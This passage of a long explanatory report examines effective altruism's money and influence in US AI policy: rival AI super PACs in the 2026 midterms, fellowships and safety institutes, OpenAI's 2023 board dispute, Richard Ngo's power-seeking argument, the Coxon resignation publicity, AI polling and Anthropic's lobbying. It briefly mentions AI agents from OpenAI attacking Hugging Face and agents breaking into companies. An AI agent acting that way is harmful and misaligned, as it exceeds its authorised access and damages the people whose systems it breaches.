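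| Meta, federal lobbying on all subjects | $24 million | 2024 | Federal disclosures |

Several rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The safety side has far more philanthropic money, most of it for research. In the elections, the two AI networks spent similar amounts, and both spent far less than Musk (more than $445 million) or the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC ($166 million).

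### The rival super PACs in 2026

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First, on the safety side, spent $15 million to help him, nearly twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. He lost in June, so the race is poor evidence that the safety side's money can win a seat. It also doesn't show that Leading the Future's money beat him, since he might have lost anyway.

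After that race, both networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in federal records that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries.

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates (85%) won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 (59%) won. These win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which earns goodwill and makes a group look effective.

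Leading the Future did worse in the close races. Its network spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost after each received more than $500,000 from the network, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The results were better for Public First, since Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written state AI laws, won House seats. But it spent $960,000 in a primary on Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who lost in November.

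Democrats won most of the competitive races in 2026, so these Republicans might well have lost whatever the AI groups did. The campaign for regulation also extended beyond Anthropic and the effective altruists. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against Buckhout.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But the group needs less from Congress than its rival Public First does. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a few friendly senators can help block a law, while passing one takes a broad coalition.

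### Fellows, think tanks and safety institutes

In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen AI fellows who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's main funder. The fellowships give congressional offices with small budgets free expert help and give fellows a chance to influence bills.

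Outside groups have funded such fellowships for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and congressional offices choose whom to accept. There is still a risk of a conflict of interest when a donor who wants AI laws pays people who help write them. Voters can judge the advice better if the office discloses who is paying for it.

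RAND is a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes press coverage saying that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. Matheny has long-standing ties to effective altruism and had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. He also joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

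In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a large part in drafting Biden's AI executive order, which included reporting rules that RAND had recommended. This is the best example of the movement's allies changing national policy. But the movement's grants to RAND may not have been the cause, since officials already knew Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, and the government regularly asks RAND for help. The influence also didn't last, because Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

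Some members of the AI safety community took government jobs. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety. He had founded a research centre that received Open Philanthropy grants, and he thought AI had a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. He had also helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, so he was an obvious candidate on technical grounds. The British institute hired Jade Leung as its chief technology officer. She had helped lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank in Oxford. The British institute's chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, the organisation with the $160 million grant.

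In 2023 few people outside this community had spent years studying how to test AI models for catastrophic dangers, so governments that wanted such tests had few other places to recruit. The institutes could study models and advise ministers, but they couldn't stop a company from releasing one. Still, if most of the experts share friends, funders and assumptions, officials may hear too little disagreement about how large the danger is.

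In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to the attorney general to ask whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent because of its activities in the United States. American law requires people to register if they do political work in the country on behalf of a foreign government, organisation or person. GovAI is British, so the question wasn't absurd, but the letter didn't show that a foreign government was directing its work. Much of GovAI's money came from American donors, above all Open Philanthropy.

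### OpenAI's board

The movement's allies came closest to controlling an important AI company in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI had come with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, which he gave up in 2021. Two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman had clear EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of an EA charity. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, did not come from the movement.

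Evidence that has emerged since OpenAI's board fired Altman mostly suggests that the dispute was about honesty. At the time, the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and many people assumed that frightened effective altruists were trying to stop a dangerous invention. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman gave directors inaccurate information about safety procedures.

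OpenAI's new board hired a law firm, which concluded in March 2024 that the previous directors had fired Altman because they lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that his conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary, and Altman was running the company again by then, but the summary matches what his opponents say about their motives.

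Effective altruism may still have mattered. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason to worry about a dishonest chief executive and less to care about the company's value. Sutskever testified that directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, though Toner disputes his account of her role. A merger would have given a company with deep EA ties control of its largest rival.

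OpenAI's board fired Altman but could not keep him out. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. The board had complete formal authority over the company, but in practice it depended on employees and investors who stood to lose a great deal of money.

### Richard Ngo's argument

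In 2024 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members intend. His examples included raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and preferring to hire people who already worry about AI.

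He gave three reasons why the community does this more than most other advocacy groups. Its members care a lot about results, and power helps achieve nearly any result. They feel that time is short and that nobody else will act soon enough. They have also focused on winning over elites rather than the public.

Ngo expected a backlash because outsiders can't see whether a group's motives are good, so they look at who would gain power if it got its way. He thought this was sensible, since people who want power can usually give good-sounding reasons for it. He listed the accelerationist movement among the reactions that had already occurred, and he predicted harder fights as more people realised that control of AI would matter. He advised informing the public, preventing anyone from concentrating power, and helping officials become competent whether or not they feared AI. Above all, he wanted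 people to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that attitude leads them to control anyone who might spoil the plan.

One reader objected that Ngo worked for a company that was seeking far more power than any safety group. Ngo had said that he left companies out because people already take their pursuit of power for granted. Another reader asked whether going to a networking event counted as seeking power. A single event doesn't, but Ngo's argument has a related weakness, because churches, trade unions and gun-rights groups also raise money, recruit young people and court politicians. Ngo gave reasons to think the AI safety community does more of this, but he didn't measure whether it does.

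Some readers accepted his description and defended the strategy. One thought that legitimacy and competent officials would do little good and that the community needed something close to its own people in power. Sankar accuses effective altruists of thinking this, and at least some people in the AI safety community do.

A later review beneath the essay doubted that Ngo's advice could have prevented the backlash. The reviewer argued that in a country as divided as the United States, any subject voters care about becomes partisan. Safety advocates need voters' attention to pass laws, so they can't avoid partisanship. The events of September 2026 fit this view, since the administration's campaign began only after AI had become an election issue, but they also fit Ngo's prediction.

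Ngo, who now works independently, has since come to worry about how AI companies "captured" AI safety, which he calls the most important lesson of the past decade. If he is right, companies racing to build AI got much of the benefit of the money, talent and public trust the movement gathered.

### Influence sought, held and hidden

The movement seeks influence, and its members say so. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people who had worked "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His possible examples were the government safety institutes and limits on chip exports. Seeking influence over laws is normal in democratic politics, and Leading the Future does it too.

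The movement's influence varies widely, but it probably dominates AI safety research, because one funder supports so many of the field's organisations. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Washington researcher complained that officials had skipped the question of whether the danger was real, but would speak only anonymously for fear of losing funding. People in the field therefore have a reason to keep doubts to themselves, even if nobody has threatened them.

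The movement has much less influence over governments. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. The movement's allies have had more success when they joined larger coalitions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, which Republican governors and child-safety groups had also opposed. The tech right had people in the White House and the Pentagon who could make policy directly, while effective altruists mostly had to persuade others to make it.

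The balance could change as Anthropic's staff grow rich. Pirate Wires expects much of the new AI wealth to pass through a few EA-aligned funders, and compares the sum to what ten Andrew Carnegies would have given. People haven't given this money yet, but Coefficient Giving is also preparing for a wave of new donations.

There is less evidence that the movement hides its money and influence. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund both publish their grants, and Weiss-Blatt based her count partly on such records. Working quietly with officials isn't the same as working in secret, although the fellowships show why it helps to disclose who is paying.

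The clearest case of concealment is Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action. Newspapers reported it as campaign money, as in Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them for about two months. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed this restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift broke the law against political contributions by government contractors. The silence made the safety side seem to have more election money than it did, which may have encouraged politicians to support regulation. Neither Public First Action nor Build American AI, on the other side, has to name its donors, so voters can't see who paid for much of either camp's advertising.

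## Whether public alarm about AI was manufactured

Sacks said in November 2025 that the movement's money had created public fear of AI. Since September 2026, he and other critics have treated the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon as their best example. Emails and timestamps can show whether people planned the publicity for one resignation, but only polls that repeat the same question over several years can show whether a campaign changed national opinion.

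### Coxon's resignation

Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematician who traded commodities before joining OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. According to the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he wasn't known for speaking up about safety, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher".

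He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for caution. The Greek news site Reporter, summarising *The Wall Street Journal*'s first story about him, says he found the company's safety efforts sincere. But he had decided that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned after about four months. He accused both his former employers of racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and wrote that their staff sincerely think AI "could kill us all" before the decade is over.

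| When (US Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development |
| 8 September, 7:46 pm | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes its story on Coxon |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts his thread |
| By about 8:19 pm | Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo share it |
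| About 8:31 pm | An AI safety employee of Coefficient Giving shares it |
| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorses the warning |
| 9 September, morning | Sanders cites Coxon in support of his bill, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois follows 42 minutes later |
| 9 September | Bret Baier of Fox News interviews Coxon, and a public relations firm tries to book him another interview |

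Most of the exact times come from amuse, a newsletter by the commentator Alexander Muse, who takes Sacks's side. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the thread had more than 115 million views by the next evening, and it later passed 170 million. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that read it.

### The case for a plan

Sacks argued on the *All-In* podcast that the *Journal* had its story ready before Coxon posted anything, that the first people to share the thread were professional advocates, and that Coxon revealed no hidden memo or incident. When *Wired* asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said "No, not yet". Sacks suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. He pointed to Coxon's time at Newspeak House, a London residence for people interested in politics and technology, and to a scholarship of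 about $20,000 in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, described a longer plan, running from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July through two bills in Congress, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, METR's investigation of the attack and Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. It found people with EA ties at almost every stage and concluded that they had "manipulated a standalone cybersecurity incident". It also noted that Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers when he posted, and that 27 members of Congress reposted the thread.

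DataRepublican became suspicious because leading Democrats, AI executives and safety advocates quoted the post so quickly. She credits another X user, Kevin Bass, with tracing money to nonprofits such as METR. She also offers a motive, arguing that effective altruists multiply even a tiny chance of extinction by an enormous loss, so they never need to explain how AI would kill anyone and can justify almost any tactic. That argument doesn't describe this warning well, whatever its merits against some longtermists. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, which would alarm most people without that calculation.

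### Checking the links

Several of the links in these accounts are wrong or weaker than they look.

The Stanford Review says Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The fund distributes his money, but he was only one of the co-founders of the institute, which Anthony Aguirre heads. The mistake matters because the Review uses Tallinn to connect Encode AI to a single controlling donor.

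The Review also calls Jason Crawford a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is best known for promoting technological progress, and he has debated effective altruists about existential risk from outside their movement. The Review mentions him because Steven Adler, one of the leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, worked at Crawford's institute. It leaves out that Adler had earlier spent about four years at OpenAI, which better explains his interest in AI safety.

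According to the Review, Anthropic is the primary funder of Public First. But even after its second gift in July, the company had given at most about 40% of what Public First's nonprofit arm had raised.

The Review says the two congressmen who introduced bills after the Hugging Face attack, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, took donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates' campaigns, so money listed under a company's name comes from its employees or from a committee they fund. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an earlier one, so the attack can't have prompted him to write the original.

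Muse lists a $1.635 million grant from Tallinn's fund to the AI Policy Institute among the payments to groups that spread the thread. But Wildeford, who shared the thread, works for the AI Policy Network, and Muse doesn't explain how the two organizations are connected.

Many of the other connections the Review reports are real but prove little. It treats having an account on the EA Forum as a sign of membership, though anyone can open one, and it reports whom the head of Redwood Research once dated. AI research is a small enough field that such connections can arise by chance. Three of the six members of one of Coxon's teams at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, went on to work at AI companies, and one of those three left Anthropic for METR two weeks before Coxon resigned.

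The investigators would fail the same test, because they have ties to Thiel. Thiel co-founded The Stanford Review and is a former colleague of Sacks. Pirate Wires, which published the most damaging report on Coxon's publicity, belongs to Mike Solana, who has long worked at Thiel's Founders Fund. Ties like these don't show that Thiel directed anyone's reporting or that Tallinn directed Coxon.

### Who planned what

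"Coordinated" can mean that Coxon briefed the press, that allies spread his post, that donors directed them, or that he didn't believe what he wrote. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an interview before he posted, and journalists often agree to hold such a story until a set time. Someone who resigns on principle and wants people to hear about it would probably do the same even if they belonged to no movement. Before Frances Haugen went public in 2021, she gave internal Facebook documents to the *Journal*, and a public relations firm helped her.

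Allies also helped to spread the post. The Hindustan Times profile says Coxon decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and that they quickly amplified him. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a partisan account, he told *The Washington Post* that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help, though he said he did this after posting. Three professional advocates found his account within 15 minutes, when it had no followers, which is unlikely to have been luck. They might have seen the *Journal*'s story and looked for him, but it is at least as likely that a friend messaged them.

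How much professional help he had is less clear. Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing, and he answered "Not at all". Pirate Wires then obtained an email from the same day in which a public relations firm, DEY Ideas + Influence, tried to book him for an interview. Two people told the publication that the firm was working with him. One of them also said that DEY had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance to overlap with Coxon's announcement, according to a Pirate Wires post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. If that is true, the firm knew about the announcement beforehand.

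Coxon gave *The Washington Post* a narrower denial, saying he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. The law professor Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, pointed out that this doesn't rule out help from individuals, or from organisations after he posted. The denial could be literally true even if Pirate Wires is right, but "Not at all" would then be hard to defend. Neither Coxon nor DEY answered Pirate Wires' questions, so the case against him rests on one email and two unnamed people.

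DEY represents Yudkowsky and has advised his institute. But Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that DEY's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, one of the fiercest critics of effective altruism. Hiring the firm shows that a person wants press coverage, but it doesn't show that effective altruists control them.

There is no good evidence that donors directed the publicity. Tallinn's fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in 2025, while Coxon was still at OpenAI. The grants help explain why people were free to promote an AI warning on a Tuesday night. They don't show that Tallinn asked anyone to promote this one, and amuse concedes that no document does. Muse is right that the messages between Coxon, the *Journal* and the advocates would settle the matter.

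Politicians didn't need to be told to respond either. Sanders had announced his bill five days earlier, so he had good reason to cite a new witness. Sacks doesn't claim that Sanders planned any of this. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic çalışanı Coxon'un istifası, geniş yankı uyandırdı*, a Turkish report on the reaction, lists people with little else in common who responded to the post, including the investor Bill Ackman, who endorsed Trump in 2024, and the left-wing host Krystal Ball.

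The evidence about Coxon's sincerity mostly contradicts Sacks. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. A person staging a scare to raise the company's value would have wanted to own some of those shares. But Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which could also gain if new rules hurt smaller rivals, so giving up the Anthropic shares doesn't remove every financial motive.

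Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who hopes to build superintelligence, thinks the publicity was a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". He calls Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who went to work in the industry and then chose when to go public. But Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, also says the fear seems heartfelt. If Coxon has held these beliefs since he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, he is less likely to have invented them for a campaign in 2026.

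Coxon's career also makes it less likely that he was a plant. He spent about three years making models more capable, and a friend who argued that pretraining was dangerous failed to persuade him to leave it. Hubinger's reply to the thread makes a company stunt even less likely. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

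None of this makes Coxon's forecast right. He offered his impression of what colleagues believe and a prediction about the effects of competition, without documents like Haugen's that readers could judge for themselves. People who rely on his word have reason to care whether he answered Baier honestly.

### Distrust before the campaign

A resignation in 2026, even if it was staged, couldn't explain the distrust that Sacks complained about in 2025. Roytburg reports that Sacks's evidence that year was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and that he blamed "propaganda money" for the gap.

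The figures match a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos had asked about the same thing in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and found favourable views among 78% of respondents in China and 35% in the United States. The gap was therefore almost as wide before most of the money arrived, and American opinion had become slightly more favourable by 2024. Canada, at 40%, and the Netherlands, at 36%, were about as sceptical as the United States in 2024, though neither was the main target of American advocacy. Ipsos also surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are richer and more urban than the population, which probably exaggerates the difference.

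Every year, the Pew Research Center repeats a question asking Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup and Bentley University also repeat a question each year, asking Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup and Bentley: more harm than good |
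|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | |
| 2022 | 38% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 51% | 31% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% |

Public concern about AI held steady in one series and fell in the other while Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety was growing fast. If donors' money were driving opinion, concern should have grown as they spent more. A defender of Sacks could say that concern would have fallen further without the money, as people got used to chatbots. That is possible, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the money created the distrust.

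The 14-point rise between December 2022 and August 2023 is the part of the record that best fits his theory. In those months the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with EA funding, published a one-sentence statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers covered both heavily. But in the same months, tens of millions of Americans first heard of ChatGPT, teachers found pupils using it for homework, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Annual polls can't show how much each of these events contributed to the rise.

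Americans rarely name extinction as their main worry about AI. Pew found in 2024 that 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In its 2025 survey, people who considered AI risky most often said that it would weaken human skills and relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear "cheating, bias, job loss" rather than the things billionaires talk about. Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks relied on, insists that the groups warning about extinction form a top-down movement. Both could be right, because such a movement can exist without having caused the public's distrust.

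### What the question does to the answer

Advocates' polls tend to show more alarm than Pew's. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute released a YouGov survey in which 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. The institute wants stricter rules, and it chose the questions and decided which results to publicise.

Public support for AI safety rules also appeared in a poll whose sponsor had no wish to hold American AI back. Gallup ran the 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China. About 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. But the question combined safety with data security, so it also drew support from people whose main worry was their personal data.

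Rethink Priorities, itself an EA organisation, showed in 2023 how much a question's wording can affect poll results. YouGov had asked about the proposed six-month pause in several ways and found support of 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. Many people will agree that AI threatens humanity when a pollster suggests it, but when Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only about 4% chose AI, far fewer than chose nuclear war.

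### After September 2026

Polls taken after Coxon's resignation show widespread fear of AI. Mowshowitz quotes figures from the Democratic pollster David Shor in which 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, almost the same as the 63% in *Politico*'s poll. Shor also found that 80% expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. In another poll, which the betting site Polymarket publicised without naming the pollster, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI.

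Shor's higher figure does not establish that fear of extinction jumped after YouGov found a little under half of Americans worried about it in 2023 and again in 2025. YouGov asked how concerned people were, whereas Shor asked whether it was likely that AI "could" pose a threat, which is easier to agree with. Asking Pew's old question again would be a better guide to any change.

Shor's surveys show that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

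Coxon's thread probably caused part of that jump, so the people who helped him spread it share the credit or blame. But they also had plenty of recent events to point to. AI agents had broken into real companies over the summer, senior executives were asking for a slowdown, and technology shares were falling. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack in his thread as a warning.

### Organised groups that look spontaneous

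Sacks has a better case against two smaller campaigns. Humans First presents itself as a populist movement for people on the right who distrust AI. The Dossier, a hostile source, says NBC News confirmed that staff of the Center for AI Safety founded the group, and that the center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. By this account, the aim was to make AI safety more attractive to conservatives. The group does have real conservatives in it, such as Geoffrey Miller, but someone who joined without knowing who founded it could reasonably feel misled.

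Irreplaceable launched in late August 2026 and planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges for October. Protos reports that the group offered its organisers $2,000 a week, that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, and that it doesn't name its donors. Unions and political campaigns also pay organisers, and students who walk out can be sincere even if the organisers are paid. The secrecy about donors is harder to excuse, though the industry's side has been similarly secretive in its use of anonymous meme accounts.

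Both groups are far too small and recent to have produced the distrust that Pew measured in 2021 or 2023. Advocates have persuaded some individuals. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, for example, convinced Casar that AI could wipe out humanity. But advocates had much less success with Congress as a whole until the summer's hacks. Soares told *Intelligencer*, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington to meet one representative after Coxon's resignation, about six came with questions.

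## Whether safety rules serve Anthropic's commercial interest

In September 2026, Anthropic was circulating its own draft AI safety bill on Capitol Hill. Sacks thinks the company wants such laws because they would protect it from competitors. Anthropic has often acted in its own interest, but mostly not in the way he describes.

### How regulation can help a regulated company

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation, because a government can keep out new competitors more easily than an industry can. The Townhall opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

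A company can capture regulation by winning lenient treatment from the officials who enforce it. It can also support a strict rule that hurts its rivals more, as Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing. Some compliance costs, such as lawyers and audits, are much the same for a company of any size. Suppose they came to $20 million a year. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. Compliance would take about 0.03% of that revenue, compared with 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue and all of it for a company with $20 million.

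Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win support. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they made money when their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups didn't need to speak to each other.

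In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen applied this model to AI. His "Baptists" sincerely believe that AI needs restrictions. His "bootleggers" are executives who would earn more if the government protected their companies from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want, because the Baptists are naive.

The model explains who supports a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. It also applies to people who oppose rules. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so it profits when they avoid regulation, even if his beliefs about progress are sincere.

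### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

Most of Anthropic's early backers look like "Baptists", people who support regulation out of conviction rather than for profit. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. (Townhall says Moskovitz led it.) Both men had funded AI safety work for years. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022, with about $500 million from FTX. Amodei later said he had sold Bankman-Fried only non-voting shares and kept him off the board. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Amazon and Google have since invested far more than any effective altruist.

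The personal ties between effective altruists and people now at Anthropic predate the company. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei was also among the first 50 or so people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Amanda Askell signed it too, and was once married to William MacAskill. When Anthropic set up the trust that helps choose its board, the first five trustees included Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, as well as Paul Christiano and a former managing director of GiveWell. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

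That year, Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she wasn't an expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated. Her husband co-founded GiveWell, so the remark gives a misleading idea of how close she is to the movement, though she is entitled to reject the label, as many people who give to the movement's charities do. Askell's statement that effective altruism was "not a theme" of Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with who the company's early investors and trustees were. After the FTX collapse, Anthropic had good commercial reasons to play down the connection.

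Anthropic's ties to effective altruism make the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge less likely, because many of the people with those ties feared AI before they had an AI company to protect. However, these sincere people now own valuable shares. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the motive to enrich themselves but still leaves them with a strong reason to want the company to grow.

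### Who the state laws cover

If Anthropic's warnings are a strategy for regulatory capture, we would expect it to support rules that burden small rivals more than itself and to show little interest in other rules. We would also expect its warnings to get stronger when it most needs money or protection.

The first prediction is the easiest to check because the bills define whom they cover. All of them base coverage on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model.

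| Bill or proposal | Developers covered | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Those who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, at a cost above $100 million | A safety plan, a way to shut the model down, yearly outside audits |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Those above 10^26 calculations, with the heaviest duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
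| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (2025) | Those above 10^26 calculations with revenue above $500 million | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours |
| The federal FRONTIER Act (proposed in July 2026) | Those above 10^26 calculations | Risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reports |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Those who train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Testing, published safety plans, outside evaluation, incident reports |

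Probably fewer than a dozen American companies meet the revenue tests, and companies below the threshold are exempt from these rules. Townhall treats the threshold as a test that companies need to pass when it warns that under a system based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it ignored smaller models, which he thought could be just as dangerous.

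The costs are harder to establish. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of almost no use for judging the costs of SB 53, which mainly requires companies to write and publish documents. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes and a company at the $500 million threshold earns in less than a day.

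The critics' argument is stronger for companies trying to catch up with the leaders. A new laboratory could spend $1 billion on research before earning anything, and Anthropic's framework would cover it. Training also gets cheaper as chips improve, so a limit of 10^26 calculations will cover more developers each year unless lawmakers raise it or add a revenue test.

The laws may also help Anthropic against companies of its own size. SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing, so complying may have cost less careful competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. But in that case the burden falls on companies like Meta and xAI rather than on the start-ups that Sacks says he is defending.

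### What the companies lobbied for

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then gave cautious approval | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Endorsed | Didn't endorse it | Didn't endorse it | Criticised it |
| RAISE Act | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | Opposed it through an industry group it co-founded | Opposed |
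| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Wanted federal rules to override state laws | Supported | Supported |

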